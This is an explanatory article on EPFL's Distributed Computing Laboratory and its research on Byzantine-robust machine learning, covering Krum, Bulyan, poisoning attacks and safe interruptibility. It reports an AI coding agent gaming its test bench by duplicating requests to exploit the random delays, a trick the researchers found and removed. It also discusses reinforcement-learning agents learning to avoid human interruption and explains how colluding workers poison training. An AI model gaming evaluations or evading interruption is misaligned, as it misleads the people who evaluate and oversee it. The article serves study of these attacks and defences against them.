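# The EPFL Distributed Computing Laboratory and its work on robust machine learning for AI safety

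## The laboratory, its members and the problem of unreliable machines

The Distributed Computing Laboratory is a research group in the computer science school of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It studies how machines that communicate over a network can complete a task together when some of them crash, malfunction or send false information. From 2017 its members studied the same question in machine learning, where thousands of machines or users may contribute to the training of a single model. Some of them later argued that resistance to bad contributors is part of AI safety.

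### The laboratory and its people

Rachid Guerraoui, a computer scientist of Moroccan, Swiss and French nationality, directs the laboratory. He has taught at EPFL since 1999, and his group has between 10 and 20 doctoral students, postdocs and interns, according to Academia Europaea's *Rachid Guerraoui*. Older press material, such as EPFL's *LPD in the News*, uses the group's earlier name, the Distributed Programming Laboratory.

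The group took up machine learning late. On his laboratory page, *Prof. Rachid GUERRAOUI*, Guerraoui describes his field as concurrent and distributed computing. The best-paper awards he lists from before 2017 were for work on gossip protocols (each machine passes a message to a few others until the whole network has it), transactional memory (a way for several processors to share memory without interfering with one another's work) and consensus (the problem of getting separate machines to agree on one value). An award from 2010 was for a paper on protocols that survive Byzantine failures, which are central to the group's later work on machine learning.

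El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote his doctorate under Guerraoui and co-wrote the laboratory's first paper on the subject. He is now a professor at École Polytechnique, near Paris, where one of his current projects is on AI safety, according to École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026). Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician, took his doctorate in Montréal and worked at MIT before coming to EPFL, where he combined research with science communication. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* credits his YouTube channel, Science4All, with more than 220,000 subscribers. He co-wrote several of the laboratory's papers and, with El Mhamdi, a 2019 French book on making AI beneficial. Hoang has also left the laboratory. EPFL's *Team* lists him at Tournesol, a video recommendation project of which he is co-founder and president, and at the company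 Calicarpa. Sébastien Rouault, a former doctoral student who took part in the laboratory's machine-learning work, is also at Calicarpa.

Later contributors include Nirupam Gupta, Rafaël Pinot and Sadegh Farhadkhani. Gupta and Pinot wrote the textbook *Robust Machine Learning* (2024) with Guerraoui, and Farhadkhani wrote a 2025 thesis on collaborative learning.

### Byzantine failure

A Byzantine failure is worse than a crash, in which a machine simply stops, because a Byzantine participant can behave arbitrarily. It may send wrong values, send different values to different recipients, or collude with other faulty participants. The name comes from an allegory about generals besieging a city, which El Mhamdi retold with three generals in the Future of Life Institute interview *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019).

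The generals camp on different sides of the city and decide by majority vote whether to attack or retreat. Their messengers are reliable. General A has good reasons to attack and general B has good reasons to retreat, but general C works for the city. C tells A that he votes to attack and tells B that he votes to retreat. A counts two votes to one for attacking, B counts two to one for retreating, and A attacks alone.

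Double-checking does not help them. Suppose A and B compare what C told each of them, and B reports that C voted to retreat, which contradicts what C told A. Either C told two different stories, or B is the traitor and is misreporting C. A receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so A cannot tell which of them is the traitor. Further rounds of reports about reports do not help either, since a traitor can fake those too.

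The same argument applies to larger groups. Suppose 34 of 100 generals are corrupt, and the 66 honest ones split evenly between attack and retreat. For an honest general who favours retreat, 34 of the 67 generals outside his camp, a majority, are liars who can coordinate their stories. The three blocs are then in the same position as the three generals were. In general, with unsigned messages, $n$ participants can guarantee agreement despite $f$ Byzantine ones only if $n > 3f$. Three generals therefore cannot tolerate any traitors, and 100 can tolerate at most 33.

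The one-third limit depends on the assumptions. If generals sign their messages, B can show A what C actually wrote, and the limit loosens. If messengers may take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a slow messenger from a dead one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in that case, even if the only possible fault is a single crash. El Mhamdi said in the interview that there is always some fraction of malicious participants that makes agreement impossible, and that it may be a third, a half or a quarter depending on the specification.

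Banks and document-sharing services routinely solve agreement problems of this sort. Suppose two people share an account holding 100 dollars, and one withdraws 10% in New York while the other deposits 10 dollars in Los Angeles. The final balance is 100 dollars if the withdrawal comes first and 99 if the deposit does, so the bank's computers have to agree on an order. The standard technique is state machine replication, in which every machine keeps a full copy of the data, and the machines agree on one sequence of commands and apply all of it to their copies. The copies on non-faulty machines then match exactly, so a client can take the majority answer and disregard a faulty machine.

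### Training one model on many machines

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, asked what happens when the machines are training a model instead of keeping accounts. A model has $d$ adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them step by step to reduce the model's error. The gradient is a vector of $d$ numbers that measure how the error changes with each parameter. Computing it exactly would require a pass through all the data, so in practice it is estimated from a random sample, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

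To go faster, engineers divide the work between $n$ machines, called workers, and a coordinating machine, the parameter server. Each round $t$ runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to every worker.
2. Each worker draws a sample from its share of the data, computes an estimate $V_i$ of the gradient and returns it.
3. The server combines the estimates with an aggregation rule $F$, ordinarily the average.
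4. The server takes a step against the combined gradient, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$, where $\gamma_t$ sets the length of the step, and the next round begins.

In Blanchard and colleagues' model, up to $f$ of the workers are Byzantine and may return any vector. They know the aggregation rule, see what the honest workers have sent and can plan together. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, as is usual in security, because a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against weaker ones and against accidents such as a stalled process. The model is more optimistic in assuming that the server is reliable, that messages arrive within the round (a missing vector counts as zero), and that honest workers draw their samples independently from the same distribution, so that each honest estimate is correct on average. The last assumption fails when workers,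 such as hospitals or phones, hold different kinds of data, and much of the laboratory's later work deals with the consequences.

Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to use replication, as a bank does. In the first, the machines agree on a sample of data, and each computes the same update from it. But every machine then has to receive the same data and repeat the same heavy computation, which eliminates the speed gained by using many machines. In the second, the machines agree on the update itself. This takes little computation and guarantees that every machine applies the same update, but the update may be a bad one, because a Byzantine worker may have proposed it and the others cannot check that it came from an honest computation on real data.

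The problem also needed new mathematics because voting, which works for bank accounts, does not work for gradients. Honest copies of an account all show the same balance, so a bank can accept the majority answer. Honest workers compute gradients from different samples, and with millions of parameters no two of their vectors will be identical. The server must therefore work with vectors that are only roughly similar, among which a carefully chosen false one may go undetected.

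### One bad worker is enough to control an average

When the 2017 paper appeared, distributed training systems combined gradients by averaging or by some variant of it. Its first lemma concerns every rule of that family, that is, every linear combination

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. The plain average is the case where every weight is $1/n$. The lemma holds that a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal to any vector $U$ it likes, and so can prevent training from converging. The proof takes one line. Let the Byzantine worker be number $n$ and let it send

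$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i .$$

Multiply by $\lambda_n$, add the honest terms, and everything cancels except $U$.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and four honest workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which sum to 4.0 and average 1.0. An attacker controls the fifth worker and wants the server to compute an average of −2. The five numbers must then sum to −10, so the attacker sends −14. The server subtracts a multiple of −2 instead of about 1, which moves the parameter about twice as far as it should go, in the wrong direction. The attacker can repeat this in every round.

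A real attacker would not know the other four numbers, but an estimate is enough. If the attacker guesses that they sum to 4.2 and sends −14.2, the average is −2.04. Adding honest workers doesn't help much either. With 999 of them averaging 1.0, the attacker has to send −2,999 to bring the average to −2, but still has complete control over the result. Setting the bad worker's weight to zero would stop the attack, but, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which worker is bad.

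A value like −14 is easy to spot among four values near 1, and for single numbers there is an old remedy, the median, which is the middle value once they are sorted. In the example above, the median is 1.0. In the interview, El Mhamdi described a billionaire walking into a room of modestly paid academics, which makes the average salary absurdly high but barely moves the median. But vectors with millions of components have no such natural order, and sorting each component separately discards the relations between them. The 2017 paper proposed Krum, a rule that selects one of the submitted vectors by its distance to its neighbours.

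The lemma is elementary and shows only that fixed-weight rules fail against an attacker who can send vectors of any size. It does not establish how much damage an attacker can still do once the server rejects extreme values, a harder question that the laboratory studied for years afterwards.

### The laboratory today

The group still works on both classical distributed computing and machine learning. EPFL's list of its 2025 publications includes papers on the resources needed for Byzantine agreement and on how blockchains react to failures. It also includes theses on privacy and robustness in federated learning, in which devices or institutions train a shared model without sharing their raw data. With the French institute INRIA, the group has also built ByzFL, a software library that simulates bad contributors and tests defences against them. In EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data*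 (2025), Guerraoui described the aim as building trustworthy AI "without trusting any individual source of data" and said this was possible.

In late 2026 the laboratory applied AI to its own oldest subject. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) presents A-greement, a consensus protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent across distant sites. An AI agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, designed and implemented it. The researchers first built the agent a working environment with notes on 22 published protocols, which people had checked against the originals; a code skeleton that handled routine communication; and a library of definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. In each of 20 rounds, the agent looked for a bottleneck, proposed a design and, if the design seemed promising, programmed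 it and measured its speed. The process, including the proof that the final design is safe, took about 24 hours and cost an estimated 198.69 US dollars in model usage. More than nine tenths of the tokens went into formalising and proving.

The resulting protocol treats data differently according to how often people use it. A nearby copy can answer read requests, and writes to rarely used entries bypass the leader that normally orders writes. Averaged over six deployments with five or nine copies, mean response time was 12.2% lower than the fastest alternative's when half of the requests were writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% were. In the write-heavy tests, reads took 56.5 milliseconds on average, against 115.0 for the best competitor, but writes were slower, at 145.4 milliseconds against 115.2, and the 99th-percentile response time was 13.8% higher.

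A-greement tolerates only crashes, meaning that its copies may stop but never send false messages. It therefore needs only $2f+1$ copies to survive $f$ failures, while unsigned Byzantine agreement needs $3f+1$. The protocol makes no progress on Byzantine failures, and Burgelin and colleagues leave other failure models to future work.

Their account of what went wrong bears more directly on AI safety. The test bench added a random delay to each message independently. The agent exploited this by sending the same request over two connections and using whichever copy arrived first, which improved the score but would rarely help on a real network. The researchers found the trick by reading the code and removed it. They also removed a flaw that the agent had copied from an existing protocol, Bodega. The Lean work had exposed that flaw and three other previously unreported errors in published protocols,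 so machine-checked proof was clearly worth the effort here.

But Lean checks a proof against a written specification, and in this case the agent had also written the model of the protocol. ICTjournal's *A l'EPFL, un agent IA fait progresser l'informatique distribuée* (2026) reports that the researchers warn about letting an AI verify its own results, because errors can enter when an idea in ordinary language becomes code, and again when it becomes a formal statement to prove. Burgelin and colleagues therefore had a human expert check that the formal model matched the program. They answer no to the question in their title, and they expect specialists to remain necessary before, during and after such a search.

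## Krum and the aggregation rules that followed it

Because one Byzantine worker can set an average to any value, the laboratory looked for a rule that picks a trustworthy gradient from those the workers send. Blanchard and colleagues showed that one obvious rule, choosing the gradient closest to all the others, withstands one Byzantine worker but fails against two. Under this rule, the server adds up each gradient's squared distances to the other $n-1$ gradients and keeps the one with the smallest total.

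### From the closest vector to Krum

The vector with the smallest total is always the one nearest to the average of all submissions, and attackers can move that average. Suppose five honest workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.6, one Byzantine worker sends 55.1, and its accomplice sends 10. The seven numbers sum to 70, so their average is 10 and the rule selects the accomplice's value. A lone attacker cannot do this, because to match the overall average exactly it would have to send the average of the honest workers' values, which does no harm.

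Another rule, called Brute, examines every group of $n-f$ vectors and averages the most tightly clustered group. It is robust but far too slow. For 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ groups. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculated that a single round would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

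Krum, whose name comes from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, combines the two ideas. It compares each vector only with its nearest neighbours, so remote vectors have no influence on the scores of honest ones. The score of worker $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|V_i - V_j\|^2 ,$$

where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of the $n-f-2$ vectors closest to $V_i$. The server uses the vector with the lowest score. Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, so a group of 100 workers may include up to 48 Byzantine ones.

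Take the same five honest values, and let both Byzantine workers send 10. The average of all seven is about 3.56. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, Krum counts three neighbours for each value:

| Value sent | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.50 |
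| 10 (sent twice) | 10, 1.3, 1.1 | 154.90 |

Krum selects 1.1. It would also select 1.1 against the pair 55.1 and 10, because the honest workers' scores would not change.

The server computes the distance between every pair of the $n$ vectors and sorts the results, which takes time of order $n^2(d + \log n)$. This is roughly $n$ times the work of averaging, but it grows only linearly with the number of parameters $d$. An earlier method for agreeing on vectors needed time of order $n^d$, which is infeasible for a model with millions of parameters.

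### The guarantee and its noise condition

Blanchard and colleagues defined what a good rule has to achieve. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $G$ an honest worker's estimate of it and $F$ the output of the rule. The rule is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient, for an angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send:

1. On average the output points in roughly the right direction, so that training moves downhill: $\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \geq (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$.
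2. Honest estimates limit how widely the size of the output can vary, so that occasional huge steps do not throw the model off course. For $r = 2, 3, 4$, $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of terms $\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1} \cdots \mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_{n-1}}$ with $r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1} = r$.

The difficult part of the proof is the case in which Krum picks a Byzantine vector. That vector's score is no higher than any honest vector's score. Each honest vector has $f+1$ vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at most $f$ of them are Byzantine, so at least one honest vector lies farther away than all of its neighbours. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound the honest scores, and so also bound the score of the chosen Byzantine vector. Since $n > 2f+2$, the chosen vector also has at least one honest neighbour, so its low score means that it lies near the honest vectors.

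"Near" depends on how much the honest estimates vary. If $\sigma$ is the typical error of an honest estimate on one parameter, the error of the whole vector is about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and the guarantee requires

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \text{where} \quad \eta^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(n-f-1)-1\big]}{n-2f-2} .$$

For seven workers and two attackers, $\eta$ is about 7.3, so the noise must stay below about 14% of the gradient's length. For 39 workers and nine attackers, the limit is about 5.5%. These limits are strict enough that the theorem does not cover the example, whose honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.26 around an average of 0.98, or roughly 26%. Krum still chose well there, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Noise falls with the square root of the sample size, so each worker would need about four times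 as much data per round to bring the example within the limit.

However, more data only postpones the problem. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise may not, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that the model reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat, with a gradient no longer than $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Attackers can use the noise to steer the result inside that region, and an almost flat region may not contain a good model.

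### The first experiments

The original preprint was purely theoretical. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), added experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and spambase, a spam-filtering dataset. Honest workers computed each gradient from only three examples. Krum did much better than averaging as the number of Byzantine workers grew. When every worker was honest, Krum learned more slowly than averaging because it uses one worker's gradient and discards the rest.

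To measure this drawback, the researchers varied the sample size and compared errors at round 500. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that this was too early. Even with 100 examples per round, 500 rounds use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through the training set. The experiment therefore measured early learning speed but did not measure the quality of the finished model.

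The paper also reports tests of Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores and so wastes less of the workers' computation. The same reviewer questioned the choice $m = n-f$, because it assumes that the server knows how many workers are honest. Krum needs the same information, since $f$ determines how many neighbours it counts. In practice an operator must guess an upper limit for $f$, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low.

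### Small disagreements across many parameters

A year later, El Mhamdi and colleagues at the laboratory described an attack on its own rule. The attack works because two vectors that differ slightly on every parameter can be as far apart as two that differ enormously on one. Suppose honest gradients typically differ by $\delta$ on each of $d$ parameters, so that the distance between two of them is about $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$. A false gradient can match the honest average on every parameter except one, differ by $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ on that one, and be no farther away than an honest gradient. In a model with a million parameters, that difference is 1,000 times the typical $\delta$.

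Colluding workers can deviate even further under Krum, because identical copies of a false vector are at distance zero from one another. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by its distances to its 28 nearest neighbours. For a false vector, 26 of these can be identical copies, so only two distances to honest vectors enter its score. The attackers do not need to see the honest gradients, because they can estimate the gradient from their own data and add the large error to one parameter.

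The researchers tried this on MNIST with 30 honest workers, 27 Byzantine ones and a network of about 80,000 parameters. They stopped the attack after 50 rounds, but the models trained with Krum and with GeoMed (which picks the vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others) had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers and kept the attack going. Krum's accuracy was down by 33% at round 1,000, and GeoMed produced no useful model. Brute, which they could test only with 11 workers, kept its accuracy.

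These groups contained the largest number of attackers that Krum allows. In another MNIST test, with nine attackers among 39 workers, Krum still failed at a high learning rate (the size of each training step). At a fifth of that rate, it withstood the attack but learned more slowly than necessary. These results don't contradict Krum's theorem, which guarantees only that training reaches an almost flat region, because the attack steers training towards a bad region of that kind.

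The remedy in the same paper was Bulyan, which takes its name from a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. Bulyan adds a check on each parameter and needs $n \geq 4f+3$ workers. With 39 workers and $f = 9$, it works as follows:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until it has selected $n-2f = 21$ of them. At most nine of these are Byzantine.
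2. For each parameter separately, the server finds the median of the 21 values and averages the $n-4f = 3$ values closest to it.

With at most nine false values among 21, the median lies between two honest values. The three values closest to it are no farther away than the three closest honest ones, so a huge error on one parameter has no effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that on every parameter the result stays within a constant multiple of the ordinary disagreement between honest workers, whereas Krum's error can grow with $\sqrt{d}$. In both experiments with 30 honest and nine Byzantine workers, Bulyan matched the accuracy of a plain average of the honest gradients.

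This protection halves the number of attackers the server can tolerate. With 39 workers, Krum tolerates 18 attackers and Bulyan nine. Bulyan also learned more slowly than averaging when nobody attacked, although samples of 24 images per worker on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10 kept the slowdown small. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault reduced the slowdown further with multi-Bulyan, which uses more of the honest gradients and approaches the speed of averaging when almost all workers are honest. But Bulyan does not relax Krum's requirement that honest gradients be accurate. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same noise constant $\eta$ for both rules.

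### Attacks hidden in the noise, and momentum

Bulyan limits an attacker to values within the normal disagreement between honest workers. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that this leaves enough room to do serious damage. In their attack, colluding workers all shift their values by a modest amount, measured in standard deviations of the honest gradients. The false values look like ordinary variation, so a rule that rejects outliers does not catch them. Honest errors tend to cancel over many rounds because they point in different directions, but the coordinated shifts accumulate. The attack defeated both Krum and Bulyan, and it worked against each of Bulyan's two steps.

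The attack exploits the noise condition. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), a later paper from the laboratory, points out that the robust rules all rely on honest gradients whose variance is small compared with their length. When the honest gradients are noisier, the rules' proofs no longer apply. A better filter would have the same problem, so the laboratory turned to reducing the noise itself.

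Its method was momentum, an old technique in which each step depends on a running average of recent gradients. Every worker $i$ keeps

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, V_i^t$$

and sends $m_i^t$ to the server instead of its latest gradient $V_i^t$. Errors from independent samples partly cancel in the running average. If $\beta = 0.9$ and the true gradient changes slowly, the noise falls to about 23% of its original level. In the seven-worker example it would drop from 26% of the gradient's length to about 6%, well inside the 14% limit. The honest vectors then lie closer together, and attackers have less room to hide among them. Pushing $\beta$ closer to 1 reduces the noise further, but the workers then send directions that were right for an older version of the model.

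The workers have to do this averaging themselves. If the server used a plain average, it could apply momentum afterwards with the same result. But Krum selects one vector and discards the others, so if the server applied momentum afterwards, noise would already have affected the selection.

Another EPFL group arrived at the same remedy. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi proved that attackers with little influence in any single round can derail training by coordinating over many rounds. They combined worker momentum with a rule that shortens vectors far from a running estimate. The group's later paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, recommends that anyone claiming robustness disclose the share of workers they assume are malicious.

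*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani et al., 2022) generalized the laboratory's momentum method. Workers send momentums, and the server can combine them with any rule from a broad class. Krum and similar rules thus became interchangeable parts of a larger method, and researchers needed a common measure to compare them.

### MultiKrum, ByzFL and the current state of the theory

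By then engineers had largely settled on Multi-Krum, now usually written MultiKrum. Flower, a widely available framework for federated learning, includes both Krum and MultiKrum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*). In the seven-worker example, MultiKrum with $m = 5$ averages the five honest values and returns 0.98, whereas Krum returns 1.1.

The theory of MultiKrum took longer to develop. The 2017 preprint sketched a proof for a slow version that reruns Krum after every selection, but left open the faster version, which scores all vectors once and averages the best $m$. In 2019 the *Supplementary proofs* to AggregaThor, the laboratory's software for robust training, established that MultiKrum satisfies the older resilience conditions and converges. In February 2026 *Byzantine Machine Learning*, by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues including El Mhamdi, proved that MultiKrum is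 robust under a newer and more informative definition, which measures how far the output can lie from the average of the honest vectors. The paper describes this as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but it is the first only under the newer definition.

Their robustness coefficient $\kappa^\star$ is the smallest number $\kappa$ for which

$$\|F - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \leq \kappa\, v_S$$

holds for every possible set of inputs and every possible choice of which $n-f$ are honest. Here $F$ is the output of the rule, $S$ is the set of honest vectors, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average, and $v_S$ is their variance, meaning their average squared distance from $\bar{x}_S$. A coefficient of 2 means that the squared error is never more than twice the variance of the honest vectors. For a plain average the coefficient is infinite. No rule can do better than $f/(n-2f)$.

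For MultiKrum with $m$ vectors, Bareilles and colleagues proved that

$$\kappa^\star_m \leq \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left((\sqrt{2}+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^2\right).$$

The argument rests on an overlap. The honest vectors number $n-f$, and so do the vectors that enter any one score, so the two sets share at least $n-2f$ members. A low score therefore forces a vector to lie close to some honest ones. (The 2026 version counts one more neighbour than the original did, which would make Krum select 1.0 instead of 1.1 in the example.)

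With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, Krum's coefficient lies between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's, with $m = 90$, lies between 0.5 and about 2.6. These figures are consistent with engineers' preference for MultiKrum, but the ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust in this case. Bareilles and colleagues do not determine the exact coefficients of other common rules, including the geometric median and the trimmed mean. They also measure error relative to the honest workers' variance, so the same coefficient permits larger errors when honest workers hold different kinds of data.

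No proof covers every combination of rule, data and attack, so developers also need to test their systems, which they can do with the laboratory's Python library, ByzFL. In EPFL's example, four temperature sensors report 6, 7, 9 and −20 degrees. Their average is 0.5, while a rule that drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest gives 6.5. ByzFL does not try to identify the faulty sensor, and here the rule also discards the honest reading of 9. Good test results are weaker evidence than a proof, because Krum and Bulyan both passed their original tests before someone designed an attack for them.

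Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot gathered these methods into a textbook, *Robust Machine Learning* (2024), which covers software bugs and poisoned data as well as deliberate attackers. Research has since moved towards networks without a trusted server. In 2025, Renaud Gaucher, Aymeric Dieuleveut and Hadrien Hendrikx extended the newer definition of robustness to such networks. *Giskard* (2026) combines robust aggregation with privacy in large decentralised systems.

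## The public argument that robustness is part of AI safety

In 2017, the year Krum appeared, Guerraoui, El Mhamdi and two EPFL colleagues also studied how to stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped, a question from AI safety research. Over the following years, El Mhamdi and Hoang argued publicly that such problems already affect AI systems used by billions of people.

### Interruptions that agents do not learn from

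Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. Interruptions change the rewards, so an agent may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford defined safe interruptibility for a single agent as learning, despite interruptions, behaviour that would be optimal if they stopped. Newspapers called the property a "big red button". El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues considered the name misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), because anyone can install a kill switch. The paper extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once.

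Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car earns a reward for speed and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but never when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore earns more by tailgating. When snow falls, Adam's brake still works but he is afraid to use it. Bob's car learned to tailgate from Adam's interruptions, and Bob never interrupted it, so a method designed for one agent does not solve the problem. A malicious Adam could use his interruptions to teach Bob's car dangerous habits. The same remedy also covers that case, and the paper describes this as resilience to Byzantine operators.

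With several agents, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. The new definition therefore concerns the learning process and sets two conditions:

1. Exploration continues. The agents still try every action in every situation infinitely often, even as $\theta_t$, the probability that they obey an interruption at step $t$, rises towards 1.
2. Updates do not depend on interruptions. If $Q^{(i)}_t$ is agent $i$'s table of expected rewards, $s_t$ the situation and $a_t$ the action, then
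$$\mathbb{P}\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = Q \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta_t\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = Q \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big).$$

To meet the first condition, agents must sometimes ignore stop commands, because agents that always obeyed might never explore. One schedule that satisfies it is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$. With $c' = 1$, an agent still ignores about 14% of stop commands at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. With a smaller $c'$, agents ignore fewer commands but explore more slowly. The schedule allows for an operator who tries to stop every agent at every step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect real systems could use a faster one.

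Whether agents can meet the second condition depends on what they see. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. An interruption tells the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. The second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random in 20% of rounds, so without interruptions it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. If operators interrupt every round and the agents obey 90% of the time, it plays 0 in 1% of rounds.

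A joint action learner sees every agent's action and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. It learns that 0 against 0 earns a point and 0 against 1 earns nothing, however often interruptions occur. An independent learner sees only its own action. It learns that playing 0 earns a point 10% of the time without interruptions and 1% of the time with them, so interruptions change its estimate. The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and to delete those rounds before it learns, which brings the figure back to 10%.

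Deletion can introduce its own bias if operators interrupt only after seeing where an action has led, because deleting those rounds makes that outcome look impossible to the agents. The proof rules this out by assuming that interruptions depend on the situation and the actions, but not on the result. It also assumes a finite number of situations, which every agent can observe fully. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that neural networks might overfit to the situations that interruptions push them into. Even when agents learn with tables instead of neural networks, interruptions can make some situations more common and so favour one stable outcome over another.

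### Poisoned recommendations and superintelligence

In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, El Mhamdi argued that poisoning was a safety problem for existing AI. His example was a video platform whose recommender averages the gradients generated by users' behaviour. Someone who searches for the Parkland school shooting finds a video claiming that the surviving students are actors. Most users who dislike or flag the video have little effect on the model. A dozen people running 20 accounts could outweigh them by commenting early, attracting replies and posting follow-up videos, because this activity makes their gradients larger. They would not need many bots or access to the platform's machines.

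This problem, he said, was much easier than giving an AI the right values, because provable remedies such as Krum already existed. These remedies need not slow training much either. Kardam, the laboratory's method for updates that arrive at different times, runs at roughly $(n-f)/n$ of the normal speed when $f$ of $n$ participants are bad, so 20 bad accounts among two billion would barely slow it.

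The example does not follow directly from the theorem about averages, though. The theorem lets an attacker send any vector, whereas a user can only click, comment and upload, and the platform decides how much each action counts. El Mhamdi acknowledged that he did not know how platforms decide this. He mentioned tests on public recommendation data in which a small fraction of contributors could distort the results, but a platform that already limits each account's influence would be harder to manipulate.

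He also acknowledged that robust rules fail without an honest majority. On vaccines, he said, most of the people posting may be opponents, since those who think vaccines are safe seldom post about them. He proposed combining robust aggregation with measures of reputation, so that recognised medical institutions would count for more on medical questions. He called this a form of "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, and compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration, which relies on experts rather than a popular vote to assess new drugs.

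In the interview, which took place at a conference on advanced AI, El Mhamdi argued that a superintelligence would not automatically resist poisoning, though he had changed his mind three times in three months. Most people he spoke to at the conference thought that it would, because a system better than humans at every task must also be better at spotting false data. El Mhamdi's reason was that even a superintelligence would have deadlines, so it would have to learn from data that it had no time to check. He imagined a superintelligence visiting a planet of intelligent plasma clouds. The clouds agree in advance to behave stupidly, so it goes home and reports that it found nothing interesting.

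His host, Lucas Perry, replied that a superintelligence would expect such tricks, since the two of them had just thought of one. El Mhamdi accepted this as the standard rebuttal but answered that working out who is lying also takes time. His argument shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee immunity, but not how vulnerable a superintelligence would be, because attackers also have limited time and computing power. His only evidence on that point came from early experiments, in which poisoning a system took far less computation than defending it.

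### *Le fabuleux chantier*

Later in 2019 El Mhamdi and Hoang published *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour"), a French book for general readers. The book argues that making AI beneficial is urgent, that it is a huge challenge, and that all sorts of talented people should therefore have the best conditions to help. Before publication, they summarised the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for criticism.

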